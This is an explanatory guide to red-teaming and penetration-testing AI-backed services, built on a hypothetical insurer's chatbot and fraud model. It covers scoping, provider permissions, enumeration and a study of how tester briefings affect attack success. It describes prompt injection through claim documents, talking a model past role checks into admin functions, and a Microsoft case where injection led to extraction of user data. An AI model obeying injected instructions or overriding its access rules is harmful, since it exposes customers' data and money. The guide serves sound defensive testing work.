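# How Red Teams Test AI Systems: Scope, Enumeration, Attack Testing and Training

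## Security tests and AI-backed services: the basic terms

Penetration testing and red teaming are long-standing ways to check the security of a computer system. In both, people attack the system with its owner's permission, then report what they managed to do. More and more of these systems contain a machine-learning model. In an AI-backed service, a trained model produces output that users or other software act on, such as a chatbot's answers to customers or a scoring program's list of payments for a person to review. Testers still need their older methods, because most of the service is ordinary software. They also need methods for testing the model, and the profession has not agreed on what to call these.

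A hypothetical insurer has two AI-backed services. The first is a support assistant on its website that reads claim documents and incoming email, answers questions about claims, and can issue small refunds. The insurer wrote the application, but the language model behind it belongs to another company, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access. The second service is a fraud-scoring model that the insurer's own data scientists trained on past claims. It has no chat window. It scores each new claim, and a high score sends the claim to a human investigator. The insurer keeps this model in a model registry, a store of successive model versions from which the live service loads the current one.

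### Penetration tests and red team engagements

A penetration test is an authorised search for as many exploitable weaknesses as possible in an agreed set of systems. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several official definitions. In the fullest, testers often make real attacks on real systems and data with the tools that attackers use, and mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access together than any one would alone. At the insurer, for example, a forgotten staff account might be of little use by itself but give access to a search across every claim document.

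A red team engagement is an authorised imitation of a particular attacker pursuing a goal, and it also tests detection and response. In NIST's glossary entry for *red team exercise*, the simulated adversary targets an organisation's missions or business processes, so the exercise tests the organisation as well as its computers. According to guidance from a catalogue of security controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing*, red team exercises extend penetration testing by examining how well an organisation can defend itself.

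The two jobs therefore produce different reports. A penetration tester who finds nine ways into the claims system reports all nine. A red team imitating, say, a gang that steals medical details for blackmail may need only one, and much of its report covers what the insurer's security staff saw, when, and what they did.

### AI red teaming and benchmarking

In Cold War military simulations, the enemy team was red and the home team was blue. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, security professionals borrowed the term for attempts to break into buildings and networks, and AI developers then borrowed it from them. Its meaning narrowed along the way. At the first Generative AI Red Team competition, held at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people signed up to make eight language models misbehave, for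 instance by getting one to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence or to give up a fake credit card number. CSET objects that red teaming in this sense is nearly all prompting. This leaves out attackers who steal the model or the data it can access, as well as models that don't take text prompts, such as the insurer's fraud model.

NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more broadly than a red team engagement. Its definition covers any structured testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often done under controlled conditions and alongside the system's developers. A client who orders "AI red teaming" in this sense could receive a thorough test that doesn't imitate an attacker or show whether the client's own staff would notice an attack.

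In practice AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system for security weaknesses, harmful output, or both. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (an LLM is a large language model) separates the two aims. Security red teaming checks whether an attack can damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the model or the system that contains it. Content-based red teaming checks whether someone can push the model into output that breaks its "behavior contract", which the developer may have written down or left implicit. Such output includes bigoted remarks, instructions for crimes, and promises made on the owner's behalf. For example, it is a content failure if the insurer's assistant tells a customer that a rejected claim will be paid, and a security failure if someone tricks the assistant into sending the money. NVIDIA assigns security specialists to judge security failures,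 and lawyers, ethicists or other domain experts to judge content failures.

Practitioners use both senses, sometimes without noticing the difference. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one participant described the work as simulating hackers who look for faults in networks and systems, while a risk manager compared it to content moderation on the internet. The interviews are too few to show which sense is more common, but they do show that a buyer and a seller may mean different things.

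Microsoft's AI red team does both kinds of work. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that it had run over 80 operations by October 2024. The team began in 2018 by testing for ordinary vulnerabilities and trying to fool classifiers, and took on harmful content later. Its testers also play users who mean no harm, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when an attacker has worked to extract it. Testing only for security would tend to miss that case because it involves no attacker.

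A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models on the same questions. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find kinds of harm that nobody has written a test for and can be tailored to a specific application. NVIDIA points out that a low benchmark score reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score shows little because a developer can patch or train a model against the published prompts. A red teamer who triggers a failure once has shown that it is possible, but not how often it will happen.

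Automated tools have blurred this line. They send large numbers of attack prompts and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, which looks much like a benchmark score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) complains that people now use "AI red teaming" so broadly that it is hard even to frame an argument about it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) goes further, arguing that most current work looks for technical faults in an existing model, whereas red teaming began as a way to criticise a plan before anyone carried it out. These objections don't make the tests useless, but they are a good reason to state in the contract which test the client is buying.

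Testing AI means attacking a client's model and the software around it, whereas testing with AI means using AI tools to attack any kind of target. The SANS course *SEC535*, whose title begins "Offensive AI", is about testing with AI. Its students use AI for reconnaissance, deepfake phishing and malware. CREST, an accreditation body for security firms, now has one scheme for providers that use AI in their penetration tests and another for providers that test AI systems. A test can also do both. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes an automated set-up in which one language model writes the attacks, another is the target, and a third grades the replies.

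### One incident under five tests

Suppose the insurer's assistant insults a customer and, a few messages later, shows him another customer's claim file. How the testers respond depends on which test they are running.

| Test | The insult | The other customer's file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penetration test | Usually outside the remit, unless the client asked for it | A finding. Testers look for the missing access check and see what else it exposes |
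| Red team engagement | Of no use to an attacker who wants data, and it may draw attention | A step towards the goal. The team also records whether anyone at the insurer noticed |
| AI red teaming, security | Of interest only if the same manipulation also breaks a security property | A finding. Testers vary the input to learn what makes the assistant hand files over |
| AI red teaming, content safety | A finding. Testers compare it with the insurer's rules for the assistant and check whether an ordinary customer could set it off | A breach of the assistant's rules, which the team would pass to security staff |
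| Benchmark | One more failure in a percentage, if the question set covers insults | Invisible. The model answers a fixed set of questions with no customer files attached |

A single attack can cause both failures. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an open guide from a community of security practitioners, describes a procedure for prompt injection in which testers run one set of attacks and grade the outputs for both exposed data and offensive language. The guide also distinguishes such tests from model performance validation, in which the owner checks a model against examples of its intended behaviour. For the fraud model, that means scoring claims whose outcome the insurer already knows. Validation may reveal that someone has tampered with a model, but it involves no attacks.

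The table leaves open why the assistant could reach the other customer's file in the first place. The answer lies mostly outside the model.

### The parts of an AI-backed service

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. When a customer asks the insurer's assistant "when will you pay for my burst pipe?", the message passes through those layers in roughly the following order.

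A message arrives at the interface, which includes the web page or app, the login behind it, the programming interface (API) that carries the message, and whatever accepts uploaded files. Penetration testers are familiar with all of these parts, and adding AI does not make them safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found an outdated video-processing component in one generative AI application. An attacker could upload a crafted file to exploit it and make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach.

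The application then adds the system prompt, standing text in which the developer sets out the assistant's role, tone and rules. Some developers also put the user's permissions there. NVISO built a deliberately insecure demonstration of this design. Each message reached the model with a note of the user's role, and the model alone decided who could use which function. No ordinary code checked the decision, so a test user could talk the model into running functions reserved for an administrator. If only a sentence in the system prompt keeps the insurer's customers out of each other's files, that is enough to explain the leak.

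The model then receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message as one run of text and produces a continuation. The provider holds and controls the model, and the insurer can see only what goes into it and what comes out.

To answer the question about the pipe, the model needs the customer's claim file, which is in the retrieval store. Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to a model's input so that it can answer from them. Beforehand, software splits the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and indexes the results. When a question comes in, a search finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, and the application adds them to the model's input. In many designs the search runs before the model receives any input; in others the model calls the search itself. Either way, the system must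 determine which passages this customer may see, and the model is a poor choice for making that decision.

Tools are functions the model can ask the application to run. The model writes a request, such as one to refund a given amount to a given customer. Ordinary code carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. A model that works this way is an agent, since it takes actions as well as producing text. One customer message can lead to several rounds of requests, in which the agent reads an email, looks up a claim and then issues a refund. Some agents also keep a memory between conversations, so text from one session can influence another.

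Output handling is what happens to the model's text after it is generated. The insurer's website displays the text, and other programs may read it. Software that trusts this text too much is open to conventional injection attacks, because a web page may run code produced by a model just as it may run code typed in by a stranger. Output handling often includes filters for offensive language or personal data. Replies can also leak on their way back to the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which an eavesdropper reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the pieces in which they were sent. The fix was to change how replies were transmitted, because the fault was not in the model.

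Logs record the messages, the retrieved passages and the tool calls. The insurer needs them to work out which file the assistant showed to whom. They also hold copies of the personal data that passed through the assistant. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to verify that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter the logs.

The training pipeline and model storage sit behind the live service. The fraud model's pipeline collects past claims, labels the fraudulent ones, trains a model, checks its accuracy and saves the result to the registry. Anyone who can add false examples to the claims data or replace the model file in the registry can change the insurer's decisions without touching the live service. The support assistant's model also has a training pipeline, but the provider owns it.

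Standards bodies now include all of this in the scope of a test. CREST's standard for testing AI systems covers prompts, retrieval, data sources, memory, tools, APIs and the downstream systems that AI output affects, according to Tarre (2026) in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides a similar scope into four areas: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and runtime behaviour.

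### Where ordinary testing assumptions fail

Conventional testers lean on three assumptions that a model breaks.

- The same input should give the same result, but a language model's output varies between runs, so an attack that fails several times may succeed on the next attempt.
- A program should keep its instructions apart from the data it processes, but a language model receives both through one channel, so a sentence hidden in a claim document can act as a command (prompt injection).
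- A person should be able to find the cause of a fault by reading the source code, but a model learns its behaviour from data and leaves no readable rule to inspect.

The difference is one of degree. Sinha and colleagues note that testers already work with software whose code they cannot see, such as closed-source services and compiled programs.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Testers describe attacks using two public catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The first, ATT&CK, is a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). The second, ATLAS, is a narrower companion modelled on ATT&CK. It covers threats to machine-learning pipelines, applications built on language models, and agents (Thoughtworks, *MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). In both catalogues, a tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is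 a method for completing it, such as scanning a network. A procedure is the exact series of steps that one attacker or tester took.

Bullwinkel and colleagues map their operations to one catalogue or the other, or both, depending on which part of the service failed. They recorded the video-file flaw entirely under ATT&CK techniques, beginning with active scanning. They used ATLAS entries when they got a model to produce illegal content by placing written instructions on an image. A leak from the insurer's assistant could fall under both if a tester first got in through a weak login and then manipulated the model.

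An ATLAS entry does not mean that criminals use the technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the catalogue has graded the evidence for each technique in a "technique maturity" field since September 2025. The grade "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A tester who cites ATLAS to show that a risk is realistic should therefore give the technique's grade as well as its name.

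The version matters too, because both catalogues change quickly. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) reports that a single project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS, and that agents were among the areas it expanded. The split in coverage between the catalogues is also changing. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds its own AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

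## Deciding what may be tested, and with whose permission

Testers may have no right to try an ATLAS technique on the insurer's assistant, even if it would work. Suppose the insurer's order is "test the chatbot". The insurer can authorise anyone to attack its own application, but not the provider's language model. The documents come from customers, doctors and repair firms, and the refund tool passes requests to a payment company. Testers who took the order literally would skip the fraud model because it isn't a chatbot, although the insurer owns it outright and could authorise almost any attack on it.

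A usable scope lists the systems, data, accounts and actions the client has authorised. The rules of engagement add limits, contacts, stopping conditions and procedures for handling data. Testers want both in writing because in many countries the same testing would be a crime without permission.

Conventional red teams settle what they may test, and with whose permission, in a pre-engagement stage. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional red teaming, and none of the AI papers reported such a stage. Research papers may leave this stage out even when it took place, so the count probably overstates the gap.

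### The questions to answer first

Testers first need to establish who runs the model. Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), an article by the testing firm Schellman, gives different advice for each arrangement. If the client calls an established provider's model over an API, the provider secures its own endpoints and network. The client still has to protect its API keys, handle the model's output safely and monitor usage to avoid the risk of a very large bill. A client that hosts an open model itself must also control access to that model. If the client has trained a model, or fine-tuned one by training it further on its own data, testers should examine the training data, the chance that it leaks, and the model's resistance to attack. The insurer needs the advice on provider APIs for its assistant and the advice on trained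 models for its fraud scoring.

In a personal blog post, *AI pentest scoping playbook*, security practitioner Devansh warns that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training and make it memorise private data. If so, a fine-tuned model belongs in scope even when the base model came from elsewhere. The post contains no measurements, but its list of questions is the most detailed one published.

The client next decides how much the testers may see. In a black-box test, they have only what a customer has. The client can instead disclose the system prompt and the list of tools, or give full access, including source code and, if the model is its own, the weights (the numbers that training produced). Full access saves days of guessing, which suits a penetration test. A team imitating an outside attacker would learn less about what that attacker could do if the client handed over the system prompt.

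AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from the Japanese government's AI safety institute, has red teams collect information including the system prompt, diagrams of the system and network, the plugins and libraries in use, the source of the training data, and results from other organisations' red teaming. They also collect details of any filters on the model's input and output. When a request is refused, testers who don't know about an output filter may credit the model with blocking something it in fact produced.

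Testers also need to know whether they are working on the live service or a copy. In a copy they can plant a hostile document in the retrieval store, while in the live service the same document might appear in an answer to a real customer. But a copy may hold fewer documents or run an older system prompt than the live service. Unless the insurer arranges otherwise, the copy still sends its messages to the provider's model through the same commercial service as the live website.

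For each tool that acts on the world, the client should say whether testers may use the real version, a dummy version or neither. If the insurer's staging copy still holds the password for the real payment account, a successful test attack would move real money. Devansh's questions cover whether the model can run code, write files, query databases or call outside services, whether an agent can start other agents, and whether anyone can switch it off.

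Every message to a hosted model costs money, and automated attack tools send thousands. A scope should cap both the spending and the rate of queries. The caps must be high enough to let testers repeat an attack and learn how often it works.

A tester can use accounts for two invented customers, each with an invented claim, to log in as one and try to obtain the other's file without putting any real person's file at risk. AISI Japan says the owner should issue the accounts and access rights, and arrange log collection, before the test starts.

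The logs also create a problem, because during a test they collect attack texts and whatever the attacks extracted, on top of customers' personal data. Copies may sit with the insurer, on the testers' laptops and with the company that serves the model. AWS (Amazon's cloud business), for example, may in limited circumstances store or review what customers send to the models on Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Devansh's rules of engagement forbid testers to take out user data, training data or weights unless the client has authorised it for a demonstration, and require them to destroy all test data afterwards.

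The last thing to settle is the stopping conditions. AISI Japan tells the two sides to agree in advance whom to call if something breaks, and to report a critical vulnerability at once, without waiting for the final report. It also suggests that staff may need to pause monitoring or ignore alerts during the test, since the attacks can trigger a large number of them. This is sensible when the model is the target, but not in a red team engagement, where the client wants to learn whether its staff notice the attack. In that case, only a few people should know about the exercise, and one of them must be reachable when someone raises the alarm.

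### What the cloud and model providers allow

Much of an AI-backed service runs on rented servers. The three largest cloud companies let customers test what they have built there without asking first, within limits:

- According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, customers need no prior approval to test their own AWS infrastructure, but only for the services on a published list. AWS does not support customer penetration tests of Connect Customer, for example, because of the risk of damage.
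- Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for Azure, its cloud platform, in June 2017. The change covers only resources that the customer owns on Azure, and testers must still follow Microsoft's rules of engagement.
- Google Cloud's *Cloud Security FAQ* has a similar answer. Customers need not contact Google, but their tests must affect only their own projects.

These permissions cover the customer's own servers and applications. Rules for the models vary much more.

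Microsoft is the most permissive. Its rules of engagement for its AI services encourage testers to try to break out of an AI system's boundaries, including by bypassing restrictions in the system prompt, as long as they work inside their own tenant (the customer's separate area of the cloud) or one they have permission to test. The rules forbid extracting model weights or training data, denial-of-service testing, and automated testing that creates excessive traffic. Testers must also stop at the first proof that a vulnerability exists and may not use it to look around inside Microsoft's network, which a red team would want to do next.

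Google Cloud's acceptable use policy bars customers from testing its services for vulnerabilities or evading their filters unless the customer's agreement expressly permits it. AWS (2025) forbids customers to intentionally circumvent safety filters, both on its own models and on those it sells from other companies.

The two best-known model developers also want testers to ask their permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing the guardrails in the company's products, for instance by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without Anthropic's prior authorisation. The policy also allows security testing of a system with its owner's authorisation. It is unclear which rule governs the most useful test of the insurer's assistant, in which a tester hides an instruction in a claim document and watches whether the assistant issues a refund. The insurer owns the assistant and has authorised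 the test, but the technique is prompt injection and the model would be Anthropic's. A tester who tries to get instructions for making a weapon from the same model is much more plainly attacking Anthropic's guardrails. Anthropic may throttle or suspend an account that it suspects of a violation, so an insurer that guesses wrong could lose its assistant during working hours.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The policies don't define "unsolicited", but a cautious tester would assume it covers a test ordered by the insurer, because OpenAI didn't request it. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners, each limited to the approved use and conditions. Its vulnerability disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation for testing. Its policy on assigning public identifiers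 to vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, which people should report through other channels.

A client may have to satisfy more than one of these companies. According to AWS, each developer whose model it offers on Bedrock has its own acceptable use policy, and AWS also runs its own abuse detection. Anthropic also applies its policy to customers who use its models through a cloud company. If the insurer had bought its model that way, it would need to check two sets of rules before the test.

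Testers can also check whether the client follows the policies. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. Anthropic treats insurance as a high-risk area, so a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. If the insurer's assistant can reject a claim by itself, the insurer may be breaking its supplier's terms even without an attack.

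### What a client cannot authorise

The insurer can authorise attacks on its application, its retrieval store, its own accounts and its fraud model. It can't waive the provider's terms or give permission on behalf of the payment company, the cloud company's other customers or the people who send it email. Privacy law still applies to the claims database even though the insurer owns it, so the insurer can't let testers read thousands of medical reports just to make the test more realistic.

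HackerOne runs programmes through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws, and its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is a text for those companies to adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report people for good-faith research on its AI systems, even if they bypass technical protections, and to exempt that research from conflicting terms of service. If someone else sues over the research, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. But the company cannot authorise research on another company's AI system, and the other company isn't bound by the promise.

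Under HackerOne's definition of good faith, researchers must be testing for, investigating or correcting a flaw, design their work to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Withholding findings until someone pays, or copying a model to build a competitor, may fall outside this definition.

Independent researchers need such promises more than hired testers do, because no contract protects them. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, people who study the security of ordinary software have company safe harbours, settled norms for disclosure and safeguards from the US Department of Justice, but research on AI safety and trustworthiness has nothing comparable. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for outside evaluation of AI. Microsoft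 offers one for good-faith security testing under its bounty programme, and HackerOne has now written the terms down, but both depend on a company choosing to make the promise.

Companies don't always answer requests for permission. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models. None replied, and the researchers left those models out of the study. A hired tester has a stronger position because the client pays the provider and can press for an answer. The request may still take weeks, so it should go out before anyone sets the test dates.

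### What the host and the red team owe each other

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should be held accountable in the same way as conventional red teams. They propose paired duties for the red team and the host, the organisation whose system is being tested. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in the last row, means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and allowing time for a fix before publication.

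| The host | The red team |
| --- | --- |
| Sets out the scope, the outcomes it wants, the attackers it worries about most, and the evidence it needs to make repairs | Contributes experience from earlier work to the rules, then follows them and puts the host's goals first |
| Gives reasonable legal protection to good-faith testers | Tests in good faith and stays within the agreed bounds |
| Establishes a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Reports vulnerabilities as the policy requires |
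| Decides who handles coordinated disclosure, does it properly if the job is its own, and tells the red team how it is going | Handles disclosure if the job is its own, and otherwise considers asking about progress |

This proposal comes from a position paper, which gives no data on whether teams that follow it do better work. A commercial client like the insurer probably won't agree to allow publication, and a testing firm can accept that. The duty to settle who handles disclosure is harder to drop, because a flaw in an AI-backed service may lie in a model that many other companies use. Sinha and colleagues cite an attack that extracted training data from models. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

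They also want red teams to limit their members' exposure when a test covers psychological harm, and to offer them support afterwards. Feffer and colleagues used software to generate their attacks, but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

### How instructions change the findings

Two testing firms given the same scope can brief their testers differently. Feffer and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They first reviewed 228 published examples of AI red teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which the instructions differed. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others set out a taxonomy of harms with criteria for each.

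They then ran an experiment with a language model as the attacker. They took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (harm to autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the vaguest version mentioned only physical harm, the middle one loss of life, and the most detailed one making a particular poison.

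The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a published automated method. The researchers aimed every attack at five target models whose licences permit such testing, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or above counted as a success. Removing failed responses left 20,812.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
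| --- | --- |
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

More detail steadily lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm. The rebound in the average at the highest level of detail came entirely from psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, vague instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most detailed ones 5.3%, probably because naming a poison triggers refusals.

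Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so those comparisons are experimental. The comparisons for examples and definitions are weaker because the five original texts already differed in whether they included them, so the apparent effect of examples may come from something else in the texts that had them. The effect of definitions was barely statistically significant. One model did nearly all the attacking and one did all the grading, although the main patterns recurred when a stronger commercial model served as attacker and then as target. The study involved no human red teamers, who might respond to a briefing quite differently.

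A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. Both effects are modest, and all the factors in the statistical model together explained only about a tenth of the variation. But because the two effects are similar in size, a low success rate could mean that the insurer's assistant is robust or that the briefing directed testers to the wrong kinds of harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate cannot be interpreted without the instructions that produced it. They ask teams to disclose those instructions, or at least describe them where the exact wording could help an attacker.

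### Enforcing the scope with software

A signed scope restrains the testers, who can read it and lose their contract for breaking it, but it doesn't restrain an agent. When a tester manipulates the insurer's assistant into misusing its tools, the assistant can do whatever its passwords and network connections allow, and nobody can be sure beforehand what it will do. The same applies to automated attack tools in which a language model chooses the next step. If the test environment is accidentally connected to the internet, the agent may act on the systems of a company that has never heard of the test.

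Telling the model which systems to leave alone isn't enough, since overriding such instructions may be the very thing the tester is trying to do. The limits have to sit in ordinary software outside the model:

- A firewall allows connections only to listed addresses, and the testers confirm before they start that a connection to an unlisted address fails.
- The agent gets passwords that work only in the test environment.
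- A stand-in for the refund tool records each request and pays nothing.
- The provider account has a hard spending limit, and someone at the client can cut off the agent's access immediately.

Sinha and colleagues likewise recommend building logging and safety controls into red-team tools. But an isolated test using a stand-in payment system that accepts every refund can't show whether the payment company's own checks would have stopped a suspicious one. The insurer can examine those checks separately, without giving an agent access to a bank.

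### A one-page scope for the insurer

Devansh thinks a scope document should run to 10 or 20 pages, with an architecture diagram and test cases for each known risk. The insurer will need the diagram and test cases as attachments, but the decisions fit on one page. Writing down the reason for each decision helps when someone asks for an exception halfway through testing. The figures here are invented.

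| Line in the scope | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| The job is a penetration test plus AI security testing. Offensive language is outside it. | The client and the testers might otherwise mean different things by "red teaming". |
| Testers may attack a copy of the assistant, including its login, uploads, system prompt, retrieval store and tools. | The insurer owns all of these and can authorise the attack. |
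| Testers may attack a copy of the fraud model and its training pipeline on isolated machines. | They can add false claims to the copy without changing any real decision. |
| Testers reach the provider's model only through the assistant. They start prompt injection tests once the provider has agreed in writing, and make no attempt to extract the model or its training data. | The provider's terms may forbid the tests, and the insurer can't waive them. |
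| The provider's servers, the payment company and customers' own systems are out of scope. | Their owners haven't given permission. |
| Testers receive the system prompt, tool list and filter settings on the first day. | The aim is to find many weaknesses in ten days, and guessing would use up several of them. |
| The copies hold invented customers, and past claims with identifying details removed. | A successful attack then exposes nobody. |
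| Testers get two customer accounts and one claims handler's account. | They can check whether one user can reach another's data. |
| The refund tool is a stand-in that pays nothing. | The assistant may obey an attack. |
| On the last two days, testers run harmless checks on the live service with invented accounts, and plant no documents. | The copy may differ from the live service, but real customers could receive an answer based on a planted document. |
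| The limits are 30,000 messages and £3,000 in provider charges. | This allows repeated attempts while preventing a surprise bill. |
| Testers keep logs on the insurer's encrypted storage and delete them 30 days after the final report. | Logs may contain passwords or personal data. |
| Testers stop and telephone if real personal data appears, if any connection leaves the listed systems, or if the live service slows down. | Each of these means that the test has gone beyond what the insurer agreed to. |
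| Testers report at once any way for a stranger to read a claim file or move money. | Customers remain exposed until the insurer fixes it. |
| If testers find an AI component that isn't on the list, they record it and ask before touching it. | It may belong to someone else. |
| Testers work from two briefings, one open-ended and one naming particular failures, and attach both to the report. | The wording affects what they find. |
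| The insurer reports flaws in the provider's model to the provider, using evidence from the testers. | The insurer has the contract, and other customers may have the same problem. |
| Both sides sign, and attach dated copies of the provider's policies. | Providers revise their terms, sometimes between the signing and the test. |

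## Finding and mapping the AI components of a target

The scope lists only the AI components that the insurer remembered. Before attacking them, the testers enumerate the target by listing its components, interfaces, permissions and data flows. In a conventional test, much of this work is finding machines, open network ports and web addresses. Testers of an AI-backed service need those too, but a port scan won't find a repair firm's invoice, which could carry a hidden instruction to the assistant.

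For an AI target, enumeration should produce five things:

- a list of components, including any models that the client doesn't think of as AI
- the identity of each model and its limits, such as how much text it accepts and whether it reads images
- every route by which untrusted content reaches a model
- every tool that a model can call, with the permissions the tool has
- every place where a model's output goes

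Each route crosses a trust boundary, a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted component. A customer's chat message is an obvious example, but claim documents, emails, file names and the payment company's replies to the refund tool are easier to overlook. Invicti, a security-testing company, points out that an instruction hidden in a retrieval store or an agent's memory affects every later session that reads it. Testers therefore record who can write content and how long it remains.

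A tool's permissions can differ from its description. The insurer's tool list might describe the claim look-up tool as reading "the current customer's claim", even though the tool's database account can read every claim. In that case, only the model's choice of claim number stops one customer from seeing another's claim. Testers need to write down what the tool's account can do and which checks ordinary code makes. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them valuable to an attacker who is already inside a network.

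Red teams need to trace each component's output because it often becomes another's input. For example, one model may write a summary into a claim file that a different model later reads.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The insurer hands over its system prompt, tool list and filter settings on the first day, so the testers start there. Client documents describe how the designers meant the service to work, but it may have been built differently or changed since.

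Public material matters most when a team imitates an outside attacker, though it can also correct the client's account of its systems. MITRE lists research papers and technical blogs among the places attackers search, since an engineer's blog post may name the software behind a service. Attackers also search cloud storage and code repositories for model files, training data and settings. MITRE grades that search "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, but grades reading the victim's journal and conference papers only "Feasible". An old model file in a public repository may have little in common with the model now in service, and downloading it may alert the owner, which matters if the red team is trying to stay hidden.

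Testers can learn what the service currently does by using it. If the assistant can answer a question about a document uploaded a minute ago, new files reach it almost at once. If it can describe a photograph, some model in the service reads images. The traffic between browser and server may contain more than the page displays. The ATLAS entry *Discover AI Model Outputs*, reprinted in D3FEND (MITRE's catalogue of defences), covers attackers who find outputs such as class scores in API responses or logs, although the service doesn't need to expose them. Suppose the insurer's website receives each claim's fraud score along with its status but displays only the status. A fraudster who reads the traffic could learn how each change to a claim alters the score. The service's behaviour rarely shows which component is responsible, however. A refusal, for example, may come from a filter rather than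 the model.

Network and cloud inventories show which components exist. With access to the insurer's cloud accounts, testers can list servers, stored models and outgoing connections to model providers. They may also find a server open to the internet without a password, which is itself a finding. MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Artifacts* lists other things to look for: software for training and deploying models, systems that manage training and test data, code repositories, and registries of packaged software. If a bill includes a charge for a model that nobody mentioned, something is calling that model. Permission records are the best evidence of what a tool can reach. An inventory doesn't show what data passes through a component, and it can miss a model that runs inside another vendor's software.

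Error messages may name a library, model version or input limit that the client has forgotten. For example, an upload that is too long may produce an error that gives the maximum length. But an error describes only the component that failed. If the assistant passes long documents to a cheaper model for summarising, the limit would belong to that model, not to the one that answers customers.

### Why a model's account of itself is only a lead

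Testers can also ask the assistant which tools it has. MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* lists this among the ways attackers learn about an agent, alongside opening its dashboard or configuration files. The answer is often right, because an application normally describes the tools in the model's input so the model can request them. Testers still need to confirm the answer another way.

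A language model produces text that is likely to follow its input. When someone asks for its system prompt, it may reproduce the prompt exactly, paraphrase it, omit half of it or make up a plausible one for an insurance assistant. The reply alone doesn't show which happened. If the model's name isn't in the input, its answer about which model it is comes from training data, which may include a lot of writing about other companies' models. The developer may also have instructed it to use a product name or to deny having certain tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that receives untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and this applies to its answers about itself too.

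If the assistant describes a policy-cancellation tool that doesn't exist, the testers may waste a day on it or put it in the report. If it denies having a refund tool that it does have, they may drop the most important tests of the engagement.

An assistant's description of its own setup has to be confirmed with evidence that doesn't pass through the model. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Configuration*, an agent's configuration files define its tools, its credentials for outside services, its system prompt and its behavioural settings. Testers with those files can compare them with the assistant's output. Without the files, they can repeat the question in several new conversations, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The best check on a tool is to get the assistant to use it, then look for the request in the stand-in service's log.

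Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation in which the team first used prompt injection to learn which internal functions an application had. The team then manipulated the model into writing a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Extracting real data showed that the model had not invented the functions it described.

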